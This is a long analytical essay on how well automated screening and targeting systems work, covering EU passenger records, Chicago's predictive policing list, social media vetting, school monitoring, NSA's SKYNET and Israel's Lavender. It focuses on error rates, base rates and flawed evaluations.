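European governments screen travellers more openly than the NSA traced calls, and they publish some totals. Under a 2016 EU directive, each country's passenger information unit receives airlines' booking records, usually 24 to 48 hours before a flight leaves. Its software compares them with databases or preset criteria.

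The databases include national police lists and the Schengen Information System, which European countries use to share alerts about wanted or missing people and objects. Checking bookings against them is a search for known names, with the difficulties of record linkage. Airlines collect what they need to sell a ticket, which can be little more than a name and a route. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), bookings contain spelling mistakes, surnames with "Mr" attached and email addresses in the space for payment details.

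The worst gap is the date of birth, which is usually missing for flights within Europe's passport-free area. In the Daniel Harris example, a booking that matched only on first name and surname would have about a 2% chance of being the wanted man's. One country told the Commission that it had to discard a large majority of its matches because its staff could not confirm them.

Preset criteria are rules that describe a kind of journey instead of a person. A rule might flag passengers who paid cash at the last minute for a route that drug couriers use. Other rules flag luggage that doesn't suit the length of the trip, or a detour that makes the journey longer and more expensive. Officials write the rules from past cases and test them on stored bookings. After arresting several drug smugglers, one country wrote rules that later led officials to a passenger carrying four kilograms of heroin.

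Drug smuggling suits this method because there are many past cases to learn from, which Jonas and Harper said was not true of terrorism. The Commission's terrorism example is a passenger whom the rules flagged as possibly travelling to a training camp. The passenger's travel history showed repeated trips to the same place and attempts to hide the destination, and the authorities later confirmed that the passenger belonged to a violent extremist group. This example shows that the rules can work, but a single case can't establish how often they do.

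The Commission collected figures for the share of passengers the software flagged and the share whose data the units passed to the police or other authorities after a person checked the match. The table gives both as numbers per million passengers.

| Per million passengers | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Passed on after a manual check | 400 | 1,100 |
| Not passed on | 2,100 | 4,800 |
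| Share of flags not passed on | 84% | 81% |

The staff therefore stopped at least four out of five flags. This is strong evidence that the software is a poor basis for action on its own, but not all the flags they stopped had identified the wrong person. Some correctly matched people wanted for offences too minor for the directive to cover. Others may have been correct matches that staff missed because they couldn't confirm them without a birth date.

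Not all of the 1,100 people whose data went to the authorities were criminals. The Commission did not report how many of them the police arrested, cleared or ignored. If all 1,100 were real targets, the precision of the automatic flags in 2019 was 19%. The true figure must be lower unless the staff wrongly discarded many real targets.

The police often don't tell the passenger units what happened after a flag. Some cite confidentiality, and investigations can take years. Authorities in one country argued that they had no legal basis for reporting case results back to the unit, since this would be a use of personal data. The units therefore often have to improve their rules without knowing which flags were right.

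The share of passengers flagged, 0.59%, measures how many people the system affects but not whether they are the right ones, since a program that chose the same share at random would affect just as few. The Commission nevertheless took the small share as a sign that the system identifies high-risk travellers without disturbing ordinary ones. It also relied on case studies, and it warned that countries counted differently, that their systems were at different stages and that the figures could not support hard quantitative analysis.

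In the most convincing of these, police started with a suspect, a drug offender they had sought for more than ten years, and a phone number they attributed to him or her. The phone's records showed which countries it had been in and when. Only one passenger, otherwise unknown to police, had flown to and from those places on the right days. The booking gave police a new name, an email address and a home address. The phone number might not have been the suspect's, but a set of dates and routes that fits only one traveller is far stronger evidence than a cash payment or an odd route.

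### What the courts and the public will accept

In June 2022, ruling on a Belgian case, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the passenger directive but read strict limits into it. The Court relied on the manual check, and told the units not to pass on a match unless they reasonably suspected the person of involvement in terrorism or serious crime. Wernick and colleagues point out that the Court did not deal with the base rate problem.

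The Court also restricted self-learning systems. A unit may not use software that can change its own criteria, or the weight it gives them, without human involvement. It also may not use software so opaque that a passenger couldn't effectively challenge the result in court. Wernick and colleagues note that the EU's later AI Act permits self-learning systems in police work under certain conditions, and that a system whose workings people can explain and correct might satisfy the Court. A fixed rule is also easier to evaluate, because its error rate can be measured over several months, while the results for a system that keeps changing may be out of date by the time they are counted.

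Countries were slow to change their laws. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, urged them in March 2025 to do so as soon as possible (*Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive*, 2025). The board wants the reasonable suspicion test to apply both before and after the screening. It says a unit must base its targeting on facts that could already support such a suspicion, not on a police officer's hunch. For flights within the EU, it recommends that countries review their choice of routes at least every six months.

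The board also said that authorities needn't show passengers the criteria during an administrative procedure, but must make sure they can understand how the criteria and the software work. If a case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake. Court review could expose a bad rule, but only after a passenger had learned of the flag and sued.

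Reasonable suspicion is a test for one person at a time, and it doesn't settle how many wrong flags a society should tolerate. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 people chosen to represent the adult population of Finland. They gave respondents descriptions of travel screening and estimated the highest false positive rate that people considered justified for safety. The rate was 14.7% for air travel and 9.7% for sea travel, although the consequences for a wrongly flagged passenger were the same.

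The air figure of 14.7% is about 25 times the share of passengers whom European software flagged in 2019. If one passenger in 10,000 were a target and the system caught them all, a false positive rate that high would mean that only about one flagged passenger in 1,500 was a target. This tolerance surprised Wernick and colleagues, who suggest that it could reflect Finns' high trust in their authorities, but also that people may find it hard to take account of harm to others. A passenger who doesn't expect to be wrongly flagged has little reason to object. The survey is therefore good evidence that Finns accept screening in principle, but only weak evidence that they would accept its results if they were wrongly flagged themselves. Respondents also couldn't compare their answers with the real system, because Finnish law keeps the details of the software secret.

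### Missed targets and missing comparisons

Neither the FBI's studies nor the Commission's figures include people whom the systems failed to flag. A customs service could estimate how many drug couriers it misses by searching some unflagged passengers at random. If it searched 10,000 and found two couriers, it would estimate about 200 per million unflagged passengers, though with so few found, the real number could easily be three times higher or several times lower. Random checks for terrorists, as in the example city, would find almost none.

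The reviews also lacked a control group of similar leads from another source. The FBI's 1.2% would be impressive if other leads succeeded one time in 1,000, and poor if they succeeded one time in 20. The bureau could have made this comparison without investigating anyone new, by applying the same definition of "significant" to a sample of the thousands of leads it received from the public and foreign governments after September 11.

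The secrecy that annoyed field agents would have made it easier to compare the NSA's tips with those from other sources. Because the agents didn't know that the tips came from the NSA, headquarters could have sent them phone numbers from several sources in the same format and compared the results without the agents favouring any source. The comparison would still have had to allow for what the FBI already knew, because a tip about someone with an open file is more likely to lead to a deportation than a tip about a stranger, whoever sent it.

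## Field evaluations of police lists and social media screening

In March 2013, Chicago police sent district commanders the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people whom a computer model had rated at high risk of being killed. The police left off others with similar scores. This accidentally created the kind of comparison group that the FBI's study lacked, and researchers could compare what happened to the two groups over the next year. The model based its scores on people's associates. Immigration agencies and schools have used software that assesses what people write, but there is much less evidence about the results.

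### Risk by association

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model from arrest records. Its first version counted first-degree and second-degree links to homicide victims. Suppose the police arrested Adam with Ben, and on another day arrested Ben with Carl, who was later killed. Ben then had a first-degree link to Carl, and Adam had a second-degree link.

The model added up the links from the past five years, gave recent ones more weight, and fitted a curve on which each extra link added more risk than the one before. The curve put some people with many links at thousands of times the general public's risk. These estimates were unstable, so the highest possible score was "500+". The model predicted who would be killed rather than who would kill, and it did not account for a person's own violence.

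Each police district was supposed to get a list of its 20 highest-scoring people, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. Headquarters staff then changed the selection using their own intelligence. Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. They told officers to visit the people on the list, to make contact when they saw them, or both.

### One year on the list

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated this first version for the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, in *Predictions put into practice*. They began with the 405 homicides in Chicago the following year.

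| Group | People | Killed within a year | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 704 |
| Arrested before, at least one link to a victim | 17,754 | 64 | 360 |
| Arrested before, no link | 855,527 | 253 | 30 |
| No arrest record | almost 2 million | 85 | about 4 |

Only three people on the list were killed, so its precision and sensitivity for homicide were both about 0.7%. Saunders and colleagues say that its members were 233 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, but they divided by the rate for people with no arrest record. Compared with the whole city, members were about 50 times as likely to be killed. This likelihood ratio is well above the 2 to 6 that Pollanen estimates for court risk tools. But homicide is so rare that the model would have needed a ratio of about 7,000 for half the people it listed to be homicide victims. The ratio of 50 is also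 very uncertain because it is based on only three deaths.

To test whether being on the list had any effect, the researchers drew a comparison group from the 17,754 people with links. They gave the most weight to those who resembled list members in age, sex, race, past arrests, earlier police contact and links to victims. After weighting, the group was about as informative as a sample of 273 people. List members still had higher average risk scores, 269 against 209, so the researchers also adjusted for this.

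The table shows how much more likely each outcome was for people on the list than for the comparison group. The last column gives the 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome within a year | Relative likelihood | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 1.0 | 0.3 to 3.9 |
| Shot | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| Arrested for murder | 1.6 | 0.6 to 3.9 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.9 | 1.2 to 6.7 |
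| Officer recorded a contact | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |

The study found no sign that the list protected anyone, but its estimates are so uncertain that the list could have halved the risk of being shot, or raised it by 50%, without the study detecting it. The test of citywide homicides was more informative. Homicides fell by about four a month when the list began, but the decline had started earlier. When the researchers repeated the calculation with a false starting date in each of the six months before, they found a similar or larger fall every time.

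The clearest effect was on arrests for shootings, although it is based on nine list members and five people in the matched group. The police explained that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, so they were using a prediction of who would be killed to look for who had fired. Saunders and colleagues suggest this may have helped solve crimes, and found that the extra contact with officers didn't account for the arrests.

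Another explanation is that headquarters staff used intelligence that the researchers couldn't match on. If the staff tended to list people they already suspected of violence, those people would probably have had more arrests even without a list. An experiment that assigned high scorers to the list at random would have ruled this out, but the police weren't willing to run one.

### How acting on a list distorts its accuracy

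The arrests also make it hard to measure how accurate the list was. In *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime*, mathbabe (2016) repeated an earlier complaint that the police arrested people on their lists and then cited those arrests as proof that the lists were accurate.

Suppose that 400 people are on a police list and another 400, equally dangerous, are not. In each group, 20 people shoot somebody. The police catch 30% of the shooters who are not on the list but 60% of those who are, because they check the list first. They will arrest 12 shooters from the list and six from the other group, so the people on the list look twice as dangerous. If detectives also arrest two innocent people because their names are on the list, it will appear to have correctly identified 14 shooters.

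Successful prevention has the opposite effect. If police visits persuaded half of the 20 listed people not to shoot, officers would arrest six people from each group. An analyst who looked only at arrests would conclude that the list had no predictive value, although the visits had prevented ten shootings.

An agency can avoid both problems by scoring everyone, hiding a random subset of the scores from its officers, and checking predictions only for the people whose scores it hid. Choosing an outcome that doesn't depend on police work also helps. Detectives' habits affect who gets arrested for a shooting much more than they affect the record of who gets shot, so the victim figures in Chicago are better evidence about the model than the arrest figures, though less precise.

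According to Saunders and colleagues, the developers later said that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by an improved model were involved in gun violence within 18 months. In the first version, 6.8% of list members were shot, killed or arrested for gun violence within a year. Some of the gain may be real, because the later model used more information. But if "involved" included arrests, police use of the list could have raised the figure, and nobody can tell by how much without knowing how many of the cases were victims.

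Later versions also used arrests to calculate the scores. An officer who watched someone because of a high score was more likely to catch that person with drugs or an illegal gun, and the arrest could then raise the score.

### What the inspector general found

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes the fifth and sixth versions of a model that estimated a person's chance of being the victim or offender in a shooting during the next 18 months. Both versions used the number of times a person had been shot or assaulted, age at the latest arrest, the recent trend in the person's involvement in crime, and arrests for violence and illegal weapons. The fifth also used drug arrests and gang membership. Younger people got higher scores. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score.

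The police scored everyone they had arrested at least once in a four-year period, even for a minor, non-violent offence. They gave no score to people who had been shot but never arrested, because the department had no identity number for them. This limited how many potential victims any threshold could identify. In the year that RAND studied, 85 of the 405 people killed in Chicago (21%) had no arrest record.

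The role of associates became harder to see, and a person with a high score could not have worked out the reason from the published factors alone. The inspector general found that by the fifth version the number of arrests alongside people involved in violence was no longer a factor. But View From The Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook* describes a young man with the top score of 500 who had never been arrested for violence or gun possession, and cites reporting by South Side Weekly that a second step adjusted each person's score according to the records of associates. RAND slides published by the National Academies describe such a step in the final model, which gave similar scores to people with many arrests in common.

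The inspector general's main criticism was that the scores were unreliable. The department didn't update them between August 2016 and January 2019, so officers were still using them almost a year after the 18-month period they were meant to predict had ended. A small percentage of the people with scores had faulty records, some of which lacked an age while others showed crimes committed after the person had died. A more general problem was that the models treated every arrest as a crime, even if prosecutors had dropped the charge or a court had acquitted the person.

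Officers also misunderstood what a score meant. About 16% of the people scored by the fifth version were confirmed gang members, but one district commander estimated that about 95% were members or associates, and an intelligence officer believed that everyone with a score was in a gang. In 2015, scores began to appear in arrest reports, where outside agencies could see them. Under a department order, a person officially warned because of a score might face harsher charges after a later arrest.

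The department had shut the programme down in November 2019. According to the inspector general's announcement, *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models*, the department agreed with the advice to close the programme properly and give any future model a clear purpose, but didn't respond to the concerns about data quality, training, outside access and continuing evaluation. The inspector general linked the closure to the end of federal funding, but the Associated Press' *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* quotes a police spokesman who attributed the closure to a new RAND review. That review found that the model might be able to identify people at higher risk of becoming victims, but its scores went out of date too quickly for police work.

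RAND's matched study and the inspector general's audit addressed different questions. Saunders and colleagues could estimate how being on the list affected people, but only for 426 people, in one year and on one version of the list. By the time they published, the department was using the fifth version, and nobody evaluated versions two to five. The researchers also had no reason to examine what commanders believed about the scores or who else could see them.

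The inspector general's staff interviewed officers and read internal records, which is how they found the outdated scores and the misunderstandings. But the audit had no comparison group and didn't test the predictions against later shootings. It also didn't report how many people faced harsher charges because of a score. Its evidence for that harm is the wording of the order, which shows that the harm could happen but not how often it did.

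### Matching applicants to their accounts

Auditors had even less information when they reviewed early social media screening. After a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, 25 senators asked the Department of Homeland Security to expand its checks of visa applicants' and immigrants' social media accounts. USCIS tested one automated tool that month and another in April 2016. ICE began a trial on visa applicants in August 2016.

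In the April trial, USCIS asked applicants to volunteer their user names. *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor to Ensure Scalability* (2017), a report by the department's inspector general, says the tool still returned some accounts that didn't belong to the applicants. Officers had to check its results themselves, and USCIS concluded that they found accounts more effectively without it. Experiments on linking accounts have also had difficulty with people who have common traits or share little about themselves.

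USCIS judged the tool's matches too uncertain, but it had never decided how certain a match had to be. The first trial sorted applicants into those with confirmed, likely, unconfirmed or no accounts, but there was no set number of confirmed accounts that would count as success. ICE listed some things to measure but had no plan for using them to judge its trial. The public version of the audit blacks out the number of people in each group, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate.

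USCIS could have run a better test with the data it already had. It could have withheld the user names that applicants volunteered, used the tool to look for their accounts, and counted the right and wrong matches. People who volunteer their user names may be easier to find than people who are hiding something, so this test would have favored the tool. If the tool had still failed, the agency would have had measured evidence for rejecting it.

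The inspector general made one recommendation, that the department set measurable goals and standards for the trials. The department accepted it and said it was developing benchmarks. The inspector general kept the recommendation open until the department could document the benchmarks.

Even if a tool finds the right account, someone must interpret the posts. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, describes USCIS documents in which screening produced few or no results, although the agency considered its threshold for flagging a post low. According to one document, officers would need "training and clear guidance" to recognise a security concern. As with the NSA's programme, finding little could mean that few applicants were dangerous or that the screening missed those who were.

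### False alarms in school accounts

School monitoring shows errors in judging content more clearly, because schools issue the accounts and normally know whose they are. Staff can also ask pupils what their messages meant. In 2025 the Associated Press analysed records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, which used Gaggle, an AI program that scans pupils' accounts for signs of danger such as threats or self-harm. Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents over ten months. School officials decided that almost two-thirds of them were not real concerns, including more than 200 that came from homework.

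About a third of the alerts were worth someone's attention. Systems that look for terrorists are unlikely to come close to that precision, partly because terrorists are much rarer than pupils in distress. The officials' judgement is a loose test, because an alert could concern a real problem without preventing any harm. The figures don't include pupils in trouble whom the program missed, or those who wrote about it elsewhere because they knew the school was watching.

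The homework alerts were irrelevant-record errors, so better matching of accounts to people would not have prevented them. A cautious response, such as having a teacher read the essay first, can make these errors almost harmless, whereas sending the police to a pupil's home would do harm each time the program was wrong.

### How officials chose student protesters

A trial in July 2025 revealed how the US government had chosen foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian protests. The American Association of University Professors and others had sued Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials. The judge described the process in *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025).

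In March 2025 Peter Hatch, who ran an intelligence office within ICE, was told to review everyone listed by Canary Mission. This website says it documents people who promote hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews on campuses. Its list had more than 5,000 names, so Hatch moved analysts from units that worked on terrorism, spying and cybercrime into a "Tiger Team" to review them quickly.

The American Association of University Professors' *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact and Requested Rulings of Law* (2025) cites his testimony that at least 75% of the team's leads came from Canary Mission. Others came from Betar, another pro-Israel group, and from senior officials. The document is one side's argument, but it gives transcript references for the figures below.

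| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Names on Canary Mission's list | more than 5,000 |
| Reports on student protesters | 100 to 200 (the judge); at least 200 (the plaintiffs) |
| Referrals to the State Department by June 2025 | more than 10, fewer than 50 |
| Proposals sent to Rubio | about 15 to 20, almost all approved |

Analysts wrote reports on less than 5% of the people they reviewed. The team excluded people mainly for being US citizens, for being neither students nor academics, for not having attended a protest, or for being too hard to identify. According to First Amendment Watch, Hatch explained that investigators dropped most leads when they found no tie to protests. Analysts had instructions to look for violence, obstruction and support for terrorist organisations, but Hatch acknowledged that many of the reports concerned students whom nobody suspected of a crime. The 5% figure therefore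 measures how many people fitted the government's description of a protester rather than how many were dangerous.

The team normally wrote a report on everybody it looked at. In this case, Hatch told it to save time by skipping reports on people who didn't fit. Most of the people it dropped therefore had no report, so anyone checking its decisions later couldn't estimate how many real threats it had missed.

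Later stages added little independent checking. If Canary Mission said that a student had written an article, analysts confirmed that the student wrote it but didn't judge whether it was antisemitic. Andre Watson, who signed the referral letters, testified that he checked only that each report was complete and readable. He approved every one he received. His letters nevertheless described some students' activities as antisemitic. John Armstrong, the State Department official who handled the referrals, had received no guidance on what counted as antisemitism and used his own understanding.

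In the files, officials also judged people by their associates. Watson's letter about Yunseo Chung, a permanent resident, mentioned a protest where people distributed Hamas leaflets. Young noted that there was no allegation or evidence that she had handed any out, and he made the same point about Mahmoud Khalil. As with the student whose dropped charge was in a police database, officials probably had the right person but read too much into a true fact.

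Armstrong defended the vetting in court by saying that mistakes could lead to attacks like the Boston Marathon bombing. The risk of missing an attacker would justify a low threshold for looking into signs of violence. It is a weaker argument for selecting people because they had protested, unless protesters are much more likely than other foreign students to become attackers. Nobody could calculate a precision for the legal test that the government used against permanent residents either. Under that test, the secretary of state must have reasonable grounds to believe that a person's presence could seriously harm foreign policy, and no later event could settle whether that judgment was right.

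According to officials' 2025 testimony, people chose these students and AI had no part in it. A website supplied most of the names, and analysts, agents and diplomats processed them. The *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a separate lawsuit with the help of the digital rights group EFF, alleges that the government also uses AI to search noncitizens' posts for views it dislikes.

The case is much stronger evidence of how officials made decisions than of how often such decisions are wrong. Officials testified under oath, and the government had to produce files that evaluators rarely see. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech*, published by the plaintiffs' lawyers, lists the internal reports on five people that the court released in January 2026. Hatch called those five reports typical,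 but the five people are not a random sample because the lawyers had built the case around them.

Young ruled that the officials had deliberately tried to discourage lawful speech, and that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as citizens. In January 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, he declared the deportation policy unconstitutional. His decision did not depend on whether the students on the list had been correctly identified.

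## Leaked documents and testimony about lethal targeting

Lawyers for the student protesters could question officials under oath and read some of the officials' files, but courts have not opened the files on people whom armies locate through their phones and kill. Public knowledge of these killings comes from secret slides that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave to journalists, from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, and, for one strike in Afghanistan, from a researcher who tracked down the man American forces said they had killed.

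### Seven phones, held out in turn

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces a June 2012 NSA presentation about finding couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The agency had metadata for about 55 million selectors seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. It also had a handful of selectors it attributed to known couriers, and its analysts wanted to find other people who used their phones in similar ways. They deliberately did not trace calls from the known phones, so this was a pattern-based search of the kind Jonas and Harper thought hopeless for terrorism.

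The program described each phone with 80 measurements of its owner's routine, contacts and travel. A second presentation, quoted by The Intercept (2015), lists behaviour that interested the agency, including overnight trips, visits to airports, taking only incoming calls and often changing SIM cards or handsets. Couriers may well do these things, but so do salesmen and people who can't afford to make calls.

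The analysts tested the program on seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM identities. Press reports described these as seven terrorists, although one courier could have had two pairs. For each pair, the analysts trained the program on the other six and checked how high the held-out pair scored among 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani selectors. They assumed that the random selectors all belonged to innocent people, which has little effect on the results, because if Pakistan had 100 couriers, a random 100,000 selectors would include about 0.2 of them on average.

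Their first detector averaged the known couriers' behaviour and scored each phone by its closeness to the average. With a threshold that caught half the couriers, it also flagged 20% of the random phones, or 43% when it used only outgoing activity. Blind guessing would have flagged 50%. Results had looked much better in earlier experiments, before the analysts limited the comparison to phones that had stayed in the region and did not belong to the NSA's closest allies. Couriers are presumably harder to distinguish from local people who travel than from a more mixed crowd.

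The second detector was a random forest, in which many decision trees vote. Each tree is trained on a random part of the examples and learns a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone has used more than a certain number of masts. A phone's score is the share of trees that vote "courier". At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the forest flagged only 0.18% of the random phones.

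To get more training examples, the analysts then searched one unit's intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the phone numbers in them and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. With these added, the false alarm rate (the NSA's name for the false positive rate) fell to 0.008%, or eight phones in 100,000.

### Scaling up to 55 million

The table applies both rates to all 55 million selectors. Nobody has published the number of couriers, so the last three rows use different assumed numbers.

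| | Trained on known couriers only | With extra training numbers |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 0.18% | 0.008% |
| False flags in 55 million | 99,000 | 4,400 |
| Likelihood ratio | 278 | 6,250 |
| Precision if there are 10 couriers | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Precision if there are 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| Precision if there are 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |

A likelihood ratio of 6,250 is excellent compared with about 50 for Chicago's list. If the figure is right and there were 100 couriers, the program would flag 4,450 phones, 50 of them couriers'. A random selection of that size would be expected to include fewer than one. The flagged pool would help an agency decide whom to watch, but 99 in 100 people in it would not be couriers. For half the flags to be correct, the ratio would have to be about 550,000.

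Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* and Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* both gave the figure of 99,000 people wrongly flagged. That figure is a projection from the worse of the two error rates, and nothing in the slides indicates that anyone drew up a list that long. The findings in the slides concern the 500 highest-scoring selectors.

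### Why seven phones are too few

The test could not have missed exactly 50% of the couriers, because there were only seven. If the program caught four of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 18% to 90%. If it caught three, the interval is 10% to 82%. The threshold is also uncertain, because the analysts set it based on how those seven phones scored. Seven different phones would have produced a different threshold and a different false alarm rate.

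The results were also unstable on another of the agency's own measures, mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by each courier's place in the ranking. The random forest scored about 1/10. One courier in second place and another in fifth would produce that score even if the other five came thousands of places down, so it doesn't show that a typical courier came near tenth. When the analysts added the extra training numbers, the false alarm rate improved by a factor of 22, but this measure worsened from 1/9.9 to 1/14. One courier slipping from second place to third would explain most of the drop.

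These doubts hardly change the precision. With 4,400 false flags and 100 couriers, precision is 0.4% if sensitivity is 18%, and 2% if sensitivity is 90%. But the miss rate matters to an agency that wants to know whether the people the program doesn't flag are safe, and seven phones provide almost no evidence about that.

The seven were also an unusual group of couriers. The NSA had already identified them, perhaps because they were less careful, and they all worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. According to one slide, phones from the same al-Qaeda groups mostly clustered together on the 80 measurements. If some of the seven were colleagues, holding one out would leave a very similar phone in the training data, making the test easier than finding a courier with no ties to the others.

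Patrick Ball, a statistician and director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made the best-known criticism in remarks to Ars Technica, quoted by Nextgov and Popular Science. He said the NSA had very few known terrorists to train the program on, and that its assessment was worthless if it had trained and tested the program on the same records. He told SC Magazine on Twitter that random forests are a good method, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

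The objection about reused records doesn't apply to the courier phones, because the slides describe holding each one out. It may apply to the 100,000 random phones, since the slides mention no separate set for testing. If the program was trained and tested on the same random phones, its trees would have learned to vote "not a courier" for each one. They would vote that way less consistently for the other 54.9 million phones, so the real false alarm rate would be higher than the reported one.

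### Numbers already under surveillance

The analysts also ran the program on all 55 million selectors. They had no list of right answers for these, so they instead counted how many of the highest scorers were "tasked", meaning that the NSA was already collecting their communications.

| | Tasked in the top 500 | Tasked in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Trained on known couriers only | 5 | 1 |
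| With extra training numbers | 21 | 6 |

Six tasked selectors out of 100 is 46 times what chance would produce, and the presentation described this as a sign that the team was on the right track. The result shows that the program tended to pick people who already interested the agency. But a selector is tasked because somebody once had a reason to watch it, which doesn't confirm that its user was a courier. The part of the list that The Intercept could read included alleged members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's spy agency and somebody described only as a "Sikh Extremist". Few of these descriptions fit a courier for bin Laden.

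The agency's estimate of the results expected by chance implies that about 0.13% of active Pakistani selectors were tasked. If the same share of all 55 million were tasked, that would be about 70,000 phones, far more than any plausible number of couriers. Analysts might also have tasked some phones because of their travel, in which case the program was repeating the analysts' earlier choices. The extra phone numbers used in training make this problem worse, since they came from the agency's reports and were probably more likely than others to be tasked. If the team left them in the ranking, some of the program's apparent successes would have been phones it had trained on.

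The remaining 479 of the top 500 were not tasked. One slide presents untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns as discoveries, so a high-scoring selector counted in the program's favour whether or not the agency already knew of it. The team was otherwise cautious, calling its findings preliminary and writing that the number of tasked selectors was "hopefully indicative" of good performance.

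Analysts could have tested the scores with a blind comparison, like the one the FBI could have made with the NSA's tips. They could have mixed the 100 top-scoring phones with 100 phones chosen for similar travel and counted how many in each group turned out to belong to couriers.

### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide shows the highest-scoring phone selector among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The team thought the phone probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slide gives his watch-list number, notes that he works for Al Jazeera, and labels him, without qualification, a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood.

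Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden, written a book about him and received several of his taped messages, one from a man who half covered his face. A reporter who travels to meet militants and collects a tape leaves much the same phone records as a courier who delivers one. The program identified someone who moved and made calls as a courier would, but it could not determine why he did so.

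Letters from bin Laden's house in Abbottabad are better evidence about Zaidan than his phone records, because they came from al-Qaeda itself. In 2010 bin Laden discussed Zaidan's plans for a documentary, told his deputies to collect the questions, and did not want Zaidan to interview the family. He also worried that someone might be monitoring the journalist without his knowledge. Bin Laden wrote about Zaidan as a useful reporter, not as a subordinate. The letters also suggest why an agency hunting bin Laden might reasonably have watched an innocent man's phone.

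Zaidan's al-Qaeda label probably didn't originate with SKYNET, because he already had a number in TIDE, the government's database of over a million names with suspected terrorist links. The NSA declined to explain why he was listed, and the presentation includes no explanation. The team used him to demonstrate what SKYNET could do, so it was treating an earlier and possibly mistaken judgement as confirmation of a new one.

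### From a flag to a strike

Nothing in the slides connects a SKYNET score to a strike, though many readers took them for a list of people to kill. Michael Hayden, the former NSA director, had said in May 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and American drones had killed thousands of people in Pakistan. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* describes a rebuttal by the Guardian writer Martin Robbins, who questioned whether and how the agency had used the program for targeting. Just Security thought it much more likely that analysts and commanders used metadata as one source among several. Popular Science added that the slides were years old and the method might have changed.

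Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reached a similar view in June 2018, when she ruled on Zaidan's lawsuit, *Zaidan v. Trump*. She accepted for the sake of argument that his name was on a SKYNET list of potential terrorists, but held that this did not make it plausible that he was on a kill list. His argument required everyone on the SKYNET list to be on the kill list, and he had not alleged that anyone on the SKYNET list had been the target of a strike.

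The rebuttal is right about the slides, and it limits what anyone can conclude from 99,000 or 4,400 false flags, but the flags can still cause harm. Suppose a flagged phone has a 1.1% chance of belonging to a courier, and an informant then names its owner as one. If informants are 99 times as likely to name a given courier as a given non-courier, the chance rises to about 53%. That would justify more surveillance, but the target of a missile strike would still have about a 47% chance of not being a courier. The calculation also assumes that the informant's judgment was independent of the score. An analyst who sees a high score first may keep asking about the man until somebody agrees.

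The law sets no figure for how sure an attacker must be, and Just Security describes a disagreement over how to handle doubt. A treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions requires armies to treat a person as a civilian when unsure. The US Defense Department's manual rejects that legal presumption and says commanders should decide in good faith on the information they have. Under either rule, belonging to a suspect network is not enough by itself to make someone a lawful target.

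Metadata sometimes leads to the right man. According to The Intercept, the CIA used phone patterns to follow an al-Qaeda courier to bin Laden's hiding place. The agency was tracking a particular person it already suspected, the kind of search Jonas and Harper recommend.

### Lavender's list

The connection to killing is much more direct in the reports about Lavender, an Israeli army system. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers and published their accounts in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. His article, *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), reports that the army used the system in the first weeks of the Gaza war to mark tens of thousands of people as suspected militants whom it could kill.

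*Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024) summarises how the targeting software reportedly worked. The army trained it on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, using photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections. The software then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with those members. At one point, as many as 37,000 people scored high enough to be potential targets.

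Some of the characteristics may have become misleading when the war began. Abraham describes a 2021 book, which he attributes to the commander of the signals intelligence unit 8200, on how to build such a system. Its examples of suspicious features include frequently changing phones and addresses. Once bombing had driven most of Gaza's people from their homes, many innocent residents did both. A program that learned its weights in peacetime would score these people too high.

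The number of people marked depended on the threshold, which changed over time. An officer identified as B. told Abraham that the total kept changing with the army's definition of a Hamas operative, and that a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Another source recalled that on days without enough targets they attacked people with lower ratings, under pressure from superiors to supply more. The army therefore set its threshold partly by how many strikes it wanted to carry out.

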